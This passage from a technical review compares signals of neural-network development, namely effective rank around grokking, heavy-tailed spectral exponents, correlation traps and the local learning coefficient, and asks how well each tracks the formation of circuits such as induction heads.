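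Where the rank fell substantially, it was still three to five times its final value when the network grokked. It took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to get close to its final value, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. The audit counts only steps after grokking, so this lag can't be negative, but its length is still informative.

Measuring rank at the grokking step can also miss differences between networks that appear later. Truong held the overall size of the weights at a different fixed level in each group of networks. Two groups at neighbouring levels had embedding ranks of about 46 and 48 when they grokked. With further training, the first group's rank fell only to 42, while the second's fell to 12.

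Truong argues that these results contradict the claim that low rank and grokking coincide. The results and the claim can both be right, since rank can start to fall when the loss drops and keep falling long afterwards.

The length of the lag depends on the architecture. Truong calculated how much of the total fall in embedding rank had happened by the time the network grokked. The share was 0.87 in a transformer without layer normalisation and 0.25 in the same transformer with layer normalisation added. Each version had only a few runs, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Rescaling the embedding vectors to a standard length left the share high, at 0.90, so some other part of layer normalisation must cause the delay.

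The share of 0.87 includes the early loss of rank that Mehendale and Chopra excluded, so it can be consistent with a steepest fall after the onset. Counted from step 0, 78% of the fall in their transformers' embedding rank also came before the onset. For the MLP input weights, the figure is 68% with the early fall included and 37% without it. Whether most of the compression in a training run comes before or after grokking can therefore depend on where the count starts.

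### An apparent lead of 1,020 steps

Three months before the audit, Truong was also lead author of *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026). It reported that spectral entropy fell below a threshold of about 0.609 before generalisation in all ten main runs, with an average lead of 1,020 steps.

This entropy describes the network's activations, not its weights. Every 200 steps, Truong and colleagues ran the transformer on 512 training examples and recorded the vectors that enter its output layer. They computed the covariance matrix of these vectors and the shares pₖ of its eigenvalues:

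normalised entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 128

The vectors have 128 dimensions, so a value of 0.609 corresponds to about 19 equally strong directions. A layer's activations can concentrate in fewer directions even if its weights don't change. If the layer computes Wx and its inputs have covariance C, its outputs have covariance W C Wᵀ, which changes when earlier layers change C.

The threshold and the lead come from different calculations. The threshold, 0.609, is the average entropy at the step when the runs grokked, so on average a run reaches it at grokking rather than before it. In a set of five repeat runs, the entropy at grokking was 0.555, 0.607, 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654, so three of the five were still above the threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a rule that detects when entropy drops by more than 0.05 within five measurements.

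This rule marks the start of the fall in entropy, but the study dates grokking to 99% test accuracy. The rank of Mehendale and Chopra's MLP weights would also "lead" if they had dated its fall from the start. Their transformers, which were almost the same size as the study's and had the same learning rate and weight decay, were more than half accurate 1,000 steps before the onset, so the entropy rule probably fired while test accuracy was already rising. The two results conflict only if the start of one change is compared with the end of the other.

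Truong and colleagues also observed a false alarm, in which a feed-forward network's entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They suggest that this architecture lacks the right bias for the task. But the feed-forward networks in the July audit and in Mehendale and Chopra's study did grok, so the training settings may be responsible.

They also tried to prevent the collapse by mixing 10% of another example's vector into each vector during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, or 8,300 steps when they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course. The result is consistent with entropy playing a causal role, but they acknowledge that mixing examples could also slow learning in other ways.

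### Three causes of falling rank

Three processes lowered rank in these networks, and only one of them is closely tied to the transition.

| Cause | Timing | Change in the singular values | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights decay | From the start of training | The many weak values shrink | Weight decay |
| Memorising components disappear | During and just after the rise in test accuracy | The many weak values shrink | Generalisation |
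| Leading directions grow | Long after test accuracy reaches 100% | The strongest values grow | Optimiser settings |

**Decay of the initial weights.** In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, weight decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at every step. The weights at step t are therefore

W(t) = 0.999ᵗ W(0) + everything the gradient updates have added and decay has left

By step 4,000, the contribution of the initial weights had shrunk to 2% of its original size. Suppose a matrix has ten learned directions and 118 random ones, all with a singular value of 1. If the singular values of the random directions shrink to 0.02, the effective rank falls from 128 to 26, even though the learned directions have not changed. To isolate what training has added by step t, analysts should therefore subtract the shrunken initial weights, 0.999ᵗ W(0), rather than W(0) itself.

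The removal of memorising components is the most likely cause of the second fall in the transformers. Their outputs came to depend on fewer directions as excluded loss rose, a rise that Nanda and colleagues associate with losing the memorised solution. At the end of training, 99% of the sum of squares in the MLP input weights lay in about 18 directions in the networks that grokked, compared with 68 to 84 in those that only memorised.

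The fall in rank therefore marks the removal of the old solution rather than the construction of the new one. Restricted loss, which tracks the Fourier algorithm, was halfway down about 1,000 steps before the rank was. Induction heads may not produce a comparable signal, because a language model trained on most of its text only once or a few times may have no large memorised solution to discard when they form. Any removal would also take longer to show. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, typical values for a language model, the weights along an unused direction take about 23,000 steps to halve.

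Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the feed-forward networks' largest singular value doubled, while the weakest 63 directions together grew by only 9%. Effective rank fell from 114 to 104, and test accuracy stayed at 100% throughout.

A small constant, ε, in the AdamW optimiser controlled this change. AdamW divides each update by the sum of the gradient's recent typical size and ε, which prevents division by zero. Once the network had learned the task, its gradients were so small that ε dominated the sum, and AdamW behaved like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000, where the effective rank was 115, with different values of ε. The rank fell to 105 with the original 10⁻⁸, fell to 95 with 10⁻⁹, and rose to 118 with 10⁻⁶. Test accuracy stayed perfect in every run, so ε determined whether rank fell or rose without visibly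 affecting the network's behaviour.

Similar weight growth may explain a late drop in embedding rank in Truong's audit. In some feed-forward networks with weak weight decay, the rank settled at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 as the overall size of the weights doubled.

### Low rank in query and key weights

The attention weights in these transformers have low rank for a different reason. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, four directions, one for each head, accounted for 99% of the sum of squares in the query weights, whether or not the network grokked. Each head needs only one query vector because the network gives its answer at the final position, which always holds an equals sign. The key weights had the same structure, except in networks whose weight decay was too weak to remove the random initial weights.

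*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) examined query weights on two tasks without this restriction, Dyck (matching brackets) and SCAN (translating commands into sequences of actions). On Dyck, the gap between the two largest singular values grew from 0.03 to as much as 1.89, but the gap was still small when the network grokked, and it widened long afterwards. The study contrasts this with modular arithmetic, where it expects one direction to dominate before grokking. The fixed equals sign could explain that difference, since it limits the query weights to one direction per head even in networks that never generalise.

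In control networks without weight decay, the gap on Dyck never exceeded 0.14. But these controls cannot show whether grokking or weight decay widened the gap. Separating the two would require networks that memorise without grokking under the same weight decay.

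## Heavy-tailed spectral exponents across training

The spectral exponent, alpha (α), measures how quickly a matrix's eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. It describes only the matrix's strongest directions, whereas effective rank reflects the whole spectrum. WeightWatcher, a free software tool, computes α for each layer of a model from the weights alone. Its developers link α to how well a network generalises, and they have tracked it through grokking and long afterwards. The connection between α and particular mechanisms is much weaker.

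### Fitting a power law

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced heavy-tailed self-regularisation (HTSR). The idea is that training regularises a network even without an explicit penalty, and that this gives the layers heavy-tailed spectra. A random matrix's eigenvalues stop at a sharp edge, while a heavy tail thins out gradually and reaches much larger values. Measuring α takes four steps:

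1. For a layer's N × M weight matrix W, with N at least as large as M, compute the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix X = WᵀW / N. These are the squared singular values of W divided by N.
2. Choose a value λ_min where the tail starts, and keep the n eigenvalues above it.
3. Fit a density proportional to λ^−α to these eigenvalues. The maximum-likelihood estimate is α = 1 + n / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ / λ_min).
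4. Repeat this for other values of λ_min and keep the fit with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Each time λ doubles, the number of eigenvalues above it falls by a factor of 2 if α is 2, 4 if α is 3, and 32 if α is 6.

| α | Interpretation under HTSR |
|---|---|
| Above about 6 | Close to random, so the layer has learned little |
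| Between 2 and 6 | The layer has learned correlations, and lower values usually mean a better model |
| 2 | Ideal |
| Below 2 | Overfitted |

Random matrix theory provides the null spectrum for this scheme, the Marchenko-Pastur law, but the claim that better models have lower α is an empirical rule from comparisons of trained networks. The upper boundary of 6 is loose because it varies with the shape of the matrix. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) develops a theory to explain the empirical rule, but it assumes that the part of a layer responsible for generalisation lies in the tail.

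For a density proportional to λ^−α, the variance is infinite when α is below 3, and the mean also becomes infinite at 2. *SETOL* treats 2 as a critical value, but its stated reason is that the variance, rather than the mean, becomes infinite below it. The mean eigenvalue of X equals the mean squared weight, so an ideal power law with α below 2 would require infinite weights. A real matrix has finite weights, so this argument alone does not show that generalisation must suffer when a fitted α falls below 2.

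The empirical rule also has exceptions. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with ones that replace layer normalisation with a function that bounds the activations. In one comparison, α was below 6 in 92% of the modified model's layers and 64% of the ordinary model's, but the modified model's validation loss was 28% higher.

### The start of the tail and the size of the matrix

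The same random weights can give very different values of α, depending on where the fitted tail starts. For example, the value weights of one untrained head in Pythia-410M form a 64 × 1,024 matrix. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, its 64 eigenvalues lie between 0.56 and 1.56 times the weights' variance. If the tail starts at the smallest eigenvalue, α is about 2.8, which HTSR associates with good training. If the tail includes only the largest 16 eigenvalues, α is about 9.8. The automatic procedure would probably start the tail above the smallest eigenvalue, because a power law fits the full spectrum badly.

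Chance variation is also large in a single head. For n independent eigenvalues, the standard error of α is approximately

(α − 1) / √n

If α is 3 and a head's tail has 20 eigenvalues, the standard error is 0.45, so a 95% interval runs from about 2.1 to 3.9. With 300 eigenvalues from a whole layer, the standard error is 0.12. These figures are rough because the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent.

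In *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, the α that He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted for small translation models depended on where they started the tail (λ_min). When they chose λ_min automatically, α for one value matrix mostly lay between 2 and 4 during training, with some early values above 10. When they fixed λ_min at 0.1, most values lay between 1.8 and 2.6. A log-normal distribution often fitted the spectra of the attention matrices better than a power law, and in those cases no single exponent describes the tail.

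The shape of a matrix also biases the estimated exponent. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) corrects for this by taking submatrices with a fixed ratio of rows to columns from each layer and averaging their spectra. This makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't give a single head more eigenvalues.

### From a random bulk to a heavy tail

HTSR describes training as a sequence of phases in which the spectrum starts as a random bulk, a few large eigenvalues (spikes) separate from it, and eventually a heavy tail forms. Not every network goes through the whole sequence. In the small networks studied in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), the bulk could remain unchanged, gain one spike or develop a heavy tail, depending on the training settings. The networks with heavy tails generalised best, and their 100 strongest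 directions aligned with the input features that determined the correct answer.

The final exponent does not show when a tail formed. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) notes that runs whose tails appear at step 5 and step 190 may end with similar exponents. It also cites experiments in which a few large training steps produced a spike and later a heavy tail, without noise from random batches. A tail can also build up from many separate patterns. In the theory of *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025), an attention head learns the directions in its target one after another, strongest first.

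*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a blog post by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives an early description of this process in language models. It plotted the singular values of Pythia models at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The MLP weights had a power-law spectrum by the first checkpoint after the start of training, and it changed little afterwards. The attention output weights stayed close to random throughout. In some layers, the combined query, key and value weights developed large outliers that kept growing late in training, but the layers with outliers differed between model sizes.

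This is too coarse to show whether the MLP spectra changed before or after induction heads formed, since Yin and Steinhardt found those heads in Pythia at about step 1,000. The post did not study circuits, and MLP blocks aren't part of the basic induction circuit. Conjecture also listed the tokens most associated with each leading singular direction of the MLP and OV matrices. These lists resembled their final versions only near the end of training, so a spectrum can reach its lasting shape long before the singular directions settle.

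Borodin and colleagues found a power-law tail in the attention heads of OLMo 2 at their earliest measurement, 20 billion tokens into training. They concluded that such a tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance.

He and colleagues measured α more closely in three English-to-Chinese translation models, with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters, which they trained for 205 epochs (passes through the data). They fitted the query, key and value matrices of whole layers, and focused on the value matrix of the first encoder layer because its tail was the clearest and most stable. In the largest model, that matrix's α was 9.92 after the first epoch, 2.44 after 50 and 3.13 after 200.

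The study proposes stopping training when the spectrum most clearly follows a power law, and argues that the model generalises best at that point, but its results contradict this. The rule selected epochs 100, 100 and 50 for the three models, and validation loss at those epochs was still 1.5%, 1.4% and 3.9% above its value at epoch 205. In the largest model, α also rose between epochs 50 and 200 while validation loss fell. The rule may save computation, but the resulting model is slightly worse. The study did not test what any attention head was doing.

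### Alpha through grokking and a later collapse

In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer feed-forward network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked near 1 million, and then fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late loss of generalisation anti-grokking.

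*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), a February follow-up, reports the same result in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. The table gives the average α over the measured weight matrices.

| Network | Before grokking | Best generalisation | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

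In both networks, α fell as test accuracy rose. HTSR predicts the best generalisation at α = 2, but the digit classifier's test accuracy peaked at α = 2.9. Prakash and Martin suggest that such a small dataset delays the convergence of some layers.

After the collapse, α fell in one network and rose in the other. In modular addition it returned almost to its value before grokking, so one could not use α alone to distinguish a network that had yet to generalise from one that had stopped generalising. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that α is distorted in this model. Almost the whole spectrum follows a power law, which makes the tail hard to separate, and many matrices have only one or a few very large eigenvalues instead of a proper tail. They recommend also inspecting the spectra by eye.

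α also varied widely between matrices around the average of 2.0. At the grokking stage, when test accuracy averaged 97%, α was 2.86 for the query weights but only 1.56 for the value weights. Four of the eight matrices were below 2, so the rule in the first table would classify half of the matrices as overfitted even though the network generalised well.

The two papers differ on whether α gives warning of the collapse. The 2025 paper reports that α in the digit classifier fell below 2 before and during the loss of accuracy. The February paper places the same crossing just after the drop and treats α as the weaker of two signals.

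### Correlation traps

Shuffling the weights gives the stronger signal. WeightWatcher randomly rearranges all the entries of a weight matrix, fits the Marchenko-Pastur law to the shuffled matrix's spectrum, and counts the eigenvalues clearly above the law's upper edge. Prakash and Martin call these outliers correlation traps.

Correlation traps cannot depend on how the weights correlate, because shuffling destroys every pattern of rows and columns and leaves only the matrix's shape and the list of weight values. An induction head's QK matrix and a scrambled copy that does nothing useful therefore have the same expected number of traps. A single extreme weight can create a trap. Prakash and Martin prove a result for large matrices that implies a weight about 42 times the typical size would do so in the digit classifier's first layer.

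In the February experiments, neither network had traps at the checkpoints before the collapse. Afterwards, the digit classifier's first layer averaged 7.5 traps, and the modular-addition network averaged 4.9 per matrix. In the digit classifier, a little weight decay reduced the number of traps and the drop in accuracy.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, a May paper, tested this signal more carefully. It added a GPT-2-style model that learned to combine pairs of facts, where traps appeared at around the point when test loss began to rise from its minimum. The paper also checked several simpler explanations at one late checkpoint of the digit classifier:

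| Change to the weights before shuffling | Average number of traps |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean weight | 36.4 |
| Reduce the largest weights slightly | 37.6 |
| Set the largest weights to zero | 22.8 |

According to the February paper, traps cause a large shift in the average weight. In the second row, removing any such shift leaves almost all the traps in place. In the last row, setting about 38 extreme weights to zero, out of nearly 200,000 in the network, removed 40% of the traps. The paper concludes that the remaining traps reflect something more complex than a few large weights, but they must still come from the distribution of weight values, since shuffling preserves only that distribution.

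The earlier papers took Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-values close to 1 as confirmation that shuffled weights matched the random law before the collapse. The May paper shows that these p-values were uninformative. All 1,000 random matrices in a control test also scored above 0.99, because eigenvalues follow their limiting distribution more closely than independent samples would. A new test compares the first layer with 1,000 simulated matrices. The layer did not differ significantly from random at steps 140 and 66,667, but at step 10 million it differed from the random law more than every simulated matrix did. These three checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the change began before accuracy fell.

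Another check found an average of 2.3 traps during the grokking stage, compared with 34 after the collapse. A few traps can therefore appear while a network still generalises. They might be an early warning of collapse, but nobody has measured how often networks develop a few traps and never collapse.

Removing traps improved the digit classifier's test accuracy. To remove a trap, Prakash and Martin edited the outlying direction in the shuffled matrix and then put the entries back in their original places. The classifier started at 50.3% test accuracy. After another 3,000 epochs of training, it reached 64.5% with repeated trap removal, 58.9% with edits to the largest weights and 50.8% with no intervention. The cruder edits to large weights therefore produced more than half of the gain from removing traps.

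Some traps are harmless or even useful. The May paper's method for finding the influential ones is to remove one trap at a time and measure how much the network's outputs change on random inputs. In the three networks, this change had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 with the change in test error. The method needs no real data, but it does require running the model, so the weights alone are not enough. Prakash and Martin also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but have not tested whether these traps affect the models' behaviour.

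For detecting when a mechanism forms, traps have little value. The modular-addition network learned its task without any.

### The missing link to a circuit

A layer's α is not sensitive enough to detect a small change in one head. Suppose a layer has 200 eigenvalues in its tail and an α of 3. If training adds one eigenvalue ten times as large as λ_min, α falls by 0.04, but its standard error is 0.14. Measuring the head separately makes the shift larger, but still smaller than the standard error. With 20 eigenvalues in the tail, the same addition lowers α by 0.29, and the standard error is 0.45.

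A larger change would be visible but still ambiguous. The exponent α depends only on singular values, so it is unchanged by the rotation described earlier, which disconnects an induction head from its previous-token head.

The closest evidence of a link between α and a known algorithm comes from an appendix to the February paper. Prakash and Martin measured how much of the embedding's Fourier power lay in the three frequencies that the modular-addition network used. Their figures add up to 28% before grokking, 89% when the network generalised and 12% after the collapse. The embedding's average α at these stages was 2.8, 1.9 and 3.6, so it was lowest when the three frequencies held the largest share of the power.

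Three stages of training are too few to establish a relationship, and many other things changed between them. Neither measure reliably tracked accuracy. The checkpoint after the collapse had less Fourier structure than the one before grokking, but its test accuracy was higher, at 60% compared with 13%. The Fourier structure also depends on the order of the numbers, which does not affect α or any other measure based on singular values.

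A limited search found no study that compares α with induction scores, or with the formation of any other named attention head. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), which examines neurons that respond to rare tokens in language models, treats an α below 2 as a possible sign of functional specialisation, whereas Prakash and Martin treat the same range as a sign of overfitting. The two studies may estimate α differently, so their cut-offs may not be equivalent, but the disagreement shows that α is weak evidence of what a layer has learned.

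## The local learning coefficient as a developmental signal

Rank and α describe a weight matrix but don't measure whether its directions affect the model's predictions. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how many directions in weight space the loss constrains. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many different weights give the same predictions. Unlike a singular value decomposition, estimating the LLC requires data, and it takes far more computation. In small transformers, the LLC's trend changes as the induction circuit forms, but the LLC doesn't simply rise.

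### Volume and constrained directions

Take weights w* at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC and c and m are constants. Apart from the logarithm, each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

If the loss rises as w² in some direction, the weights that keep the loss within ε of its minimum span a width proportional to ε^½, so that direction adds ½ to the LLC. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ adds ¼, and an unused direction adds nothing. A model with three weights and the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ therefore has an LLC of ¾. The LLC is still ¾ if the loss is 100w₁² + w₂⁴, because steeper curvature changes the width by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

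### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. The standard estimator perturbs the weights at random and measures how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

Here ℓ is the loss, n is the number of data samples and β is an inverse temperature. The average E is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − ½γ ‖w − w*‖²)

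The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps them near the checkpoint. If γ is small enough to ignore, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for a quadratic direction and 1/(4nβ) for a quartic one. Multiplying by nβ gives the expected values, ½ and ¼.

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise, produces the draws:

1. Start at the checkpoint's weights w*.
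2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data.
3. Move the weights by −½s (nβ ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)), where s is the step size, and add Gaussian noise with variance s to each weight.
4. Record the loss and repeat from step 2. Average the results over all steps and several independent chains.

For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100 sequences and a step size of 0.001. In theory, nβ should be n / ln n, which is about 72,000 for a million samples. They used 100 / ln 100, or 21.7, because the recommended value requires tiny steps and long chains. For a given LLC, λ, the average rise in loss above the checkpoint is λ/(nβ), so their setting makes this rise over 3,000 times as large as the recommended value would.

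The sampling can fail in several ways. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate diverges. If the steps are too small, it doesn't settle before the chain ends. If γ is too small, the chain moves to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. Settings that work at the end of training may fail at early checkpoints. A single step size also has to suit every weight. *AdamSGLD*, a variant described in *From Global to Local* (2025), avoids this by scaling each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

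A more basic problem is that the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates when γ was large enough, but they describe why this works as an open problem. Researchers can check estimates against exact values only in models simple enough to have a known LLC, which excludes transformers. In one of these simple models, *Learning under Singularity* (2024) obtained 6.33 where the exact value is 6.

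### An exact link between LLC and rank

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the LLC depends directly on the rank of a product of matrices. Suppose the network computes ABx, where B writes to k hidden units and A reads from them, and there are d inputs and d outputs, with d at least as large as k. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the LLC for such networks in 2005. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, write the result as

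λ = ½ r(2d − r) + ½ ((d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋)

where r is the rank of the true product and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, this gives:

| Rank of the true product | LLC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 |

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) derives the same values from a more general formula for products of any number of matrices.

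The network has 32 weights. If the product has full rank, 16 combinations of weights control its 16 entries, and each adds ½ to the LLC, for a total of 8. The other 16 combinations only change the basis of the hidden units. A zero product can arise in more ways. For example, B can write to two hidden dimensions while A reads only from the other two. Pairs like this form a 20-dimensional set, which leaves 12 constrained directions and an LLC of 6.

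A QK matrix is also a product of two matrices, so Varadarajan and colleagues apply the formula to an attention head. With the dimensions of a head in Pythia-410M, the LLC would rise from 32,256 at rank 0 to 63,488 at rank 64, about 490 per unit of rank.

This suggests that a fall in a head's rank should lower the LLC, but the formula uses exact rank, which hardly ever changes in a real head. For example, a 4 × 4 product has an LLC of 8 whether its singular values are 1, 1, 1 and 1 (effective rank 4) or 100, 1, 1 and 1 (effective rank 1.18). A head in Pythia-410M that keeps all 64 directions throughout training would have a constant LLC of 63,488, whatever happened to its effective rank.

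The conditions are also strict. In the model that Varadarajan and colleagues analyse, only the query and key weights can change, another head of the same form generates the correct answers, and every change to the QK product affects the attention pattern. If the true product has less than full rank, the unused parts of both factors must be exactly zero. In a full transformer, other weights can compensate for a change in one head, and some of the head's directions may never affect its output on real text. Rotary embeddings remove much of the freedom to change basis that the formula counts. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that extending the result to a full transformer needs more work.

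### Five stages in a two-layer language model

The evidence for the LLC as a developmental signal is experimental. Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide the training of their attention-only model, described earlier, into five stages without first deciding which mechanisms to look for. They estimated the LLC at each checkpoint, fitted a smooth curve, and computed its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They set the stage boundaries where the slope was zero or nearly zero.

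The motivation comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution is approximately the one that minimises

n ℓ(w*) + λ log n

With little data, the Bayesian posterior can favor a simple solution over a complex one with lower loss. As the number of samples grows, the loss matters more, and the posterior can shift to the complex solution. If the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its LLC is higher by 10, the shift happens at about 9,100 samples. Between such shifts, the LLC should stay flat. Training by gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy.

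The stage boundaries fell at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. In the first four stages, listed in the earlier table, the model learned which token tends to follow which (LM1), learned common short sequences (LM2), formed previous-token heads (LM3) and formed induction heads (LM4). Hoogland and colleagues identified no major change in the last stage, LM5.

The LLC fell during LM3, so by this measure the model became simpler while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. Someone looking only for a rise in the LLC would have missed this change. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain the fall, but they did not establish the cause.

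The LLC also appeared to fall between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer model, which cannot form an induction circuit, so the fall is not specific to induction. In both models, it came before a bump in the loss, so it may be a sign of a broader reorganisation that precedes rapid improvement.

The first four stages appeared in all five runs, which used different random seeds, and in three of those runs the last stage split further. But the stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how flat the curve has to be, and whether the analysis uses the training step or its logarithm. Once these choices are fixed, the procedure is automatic.

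### Separate curves for heads and types of data

The LLC of a whole model cannot show which head changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) adapts it in two ways. The weight-refined LLC perturbs one head and freezes the rest of the model. The data-refined LLC replaces the training data with another dataset, such as code. Combining the two measures how tightly a given kind of data constrains a given head.

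In the same kind of two-layer model, the heads' weight-refined LLC curves started out similar and then diverged. Given only these curves, a standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by function, separating induction heads from previous-token heads, heads that attend to the current token, and "multigram" heads, which help predict memorised combinations of tokens. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorised more combinations, while induction heads had a low LLC, which fits the idea that a simple rule can describe them.

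None of the spectral measures covered so far has sorted heads into functional types this well. But the clustering used each head's curve over the whole of training, and Wang and colleagues relied on behavioural tests to name the groups. The result doesn't show that the method could identify a future induction head partway through a run.

The two induction heads had almost the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but one had a noticeably higher value when the LLC was measured on code, a difference that the heads' weights alone would not show. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this one did involve more punctuation and special characters.

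Wang and colleagues also used the method to look for a previously undescribed mechanism. They trained a one-layer transformer and measured the two-layer model's LLC on text generated by the one-layer model, which contains only patterns simple enough for one layer. From LM3 onwards, the LLC on this text fell relative to the LLC on ordinary text in all the heads. It fell unexpectedly far in the first layer's multigram heads, which led them to evidence of a circuit that coordinates heads across layers to predict more complex combinations. This use is closer to the original purpose of a general detector than rediscovering induction heads.

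### Rank and LLC in the same training run

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) measured both rank and LLC in one-layer attention-only models that learned to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. Its "circuit rank" is the sum of the ordinary ranks of every head's QK and OV matrices, where the matrices are expressed in terms of tokens. The main model has two heads, each with two matrices that start at rank 48, so its circuit rank starts at 192.

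The LLC rose quickly while the model learned to sort, then levelled off. At this point, both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the heads divided the numbers between them, and both the LLC and the circuit rank fell. The split also occurred without weight decay. The shared fall is less informative than it looks, because Urdshals and Urdshals used the start of the fall in rank to help decide when the new stage began.

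In a model without layer normalisation, weight decay lowered the circuit rank substantially while accuracy was still only 20%, but the LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them. In that run, the LLC tracked the functional change better than rank did. A fall in the LLC can't be specific to this division, though, since the LLC also fell slightly in a model with only one head.

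When the numbers in the training lists were closer together, one head's share of the range kept shrinking and the LLC kept falling. When the LLC reached its minimum, this head began to suppress the tokens the other head copied, a pattern also found in GPT-2. The drop in the LLC therefore accompanied two kinds of specialisation.

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked singular values and the LLC together in a small transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its context. Its embedding matrix has five singular values. Near the end of the stage when in-context learning developed, one shrank until its direction accounted for 2.9% of the variance in the embedded inputs, compared with about 24% for each of the others. The LLC began to rise more slowly at around the same time.

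The matrix formula suggests why. If one linear layer loses a direction, the next layer's weights for that direction no longer affect the output. If the next layer has 64 outputs, that would free 64 weights and lower the LLC by 32. But the direction never disappeared completely, and layer normalisation separates the embedding from the next layer, so the calculation doesn't strictly apply. The LLC fell markedly only later, as many layer-normalisation weights shrank to zero.

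### The LLC at a billion parameters

In November, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested the LLC more strictly than earlier work had, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to identify a 26-component bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B, then compared loss geometry with causal effects for all 144 heads and MLP blocks at 154 checkpoints. Earlier work had applied LLC-based methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but without an independently identified circuit for comparison.

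Standard SGLD settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimate described a region far from the checkpoint. When the localisation was tight enough to preserve the predictions, the samples depended almost entirely on the localisation term.

Ji and colleagues instead confined their perturbations to a region where predictions barely changed. There, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the estimate for one component was close to

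½ Σᵢ κμᵢ / (1 + κμᵢ)

Each μᵢ is the curvature of the loss in one direction, and κ combines the inverse temperature with the allowed size of the perturbations. If κμᵢ is large, the direction adds almost ½, as in the exact theory. If κμᵢ is small, the direction adds about ½κμᵢ. With κ = 100, a direction with a curvature of 1 adds 0.495, and one with a curvature of 0.001 adds 0.045.

The choice of κ mattered for Pythia-1B because the directions did not fall into two clear groups. Raising κ from 10,000 to a million increased the LLC estimate about 16-fold. An estimate at this scale is therefore meaningful only alongside its settings, and researchers have to keep those settings constant to compare checkpoints.

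At small κ, the estimate measures total curvature. Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from disabling it, after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. But replacing the component's own damage with the median damage across the model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the signal was a trend that all the components shared.

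At large κ, the estimate counts constrained directions and was more specific to each component. Its correlation with changes in causal effect was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those in it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components gained influence by strengthening directions that the loss already constrained. Similarly, in the minimal induction model by Muşat and colleagues, all the matching directions can strengthen together without changing the effective rank.

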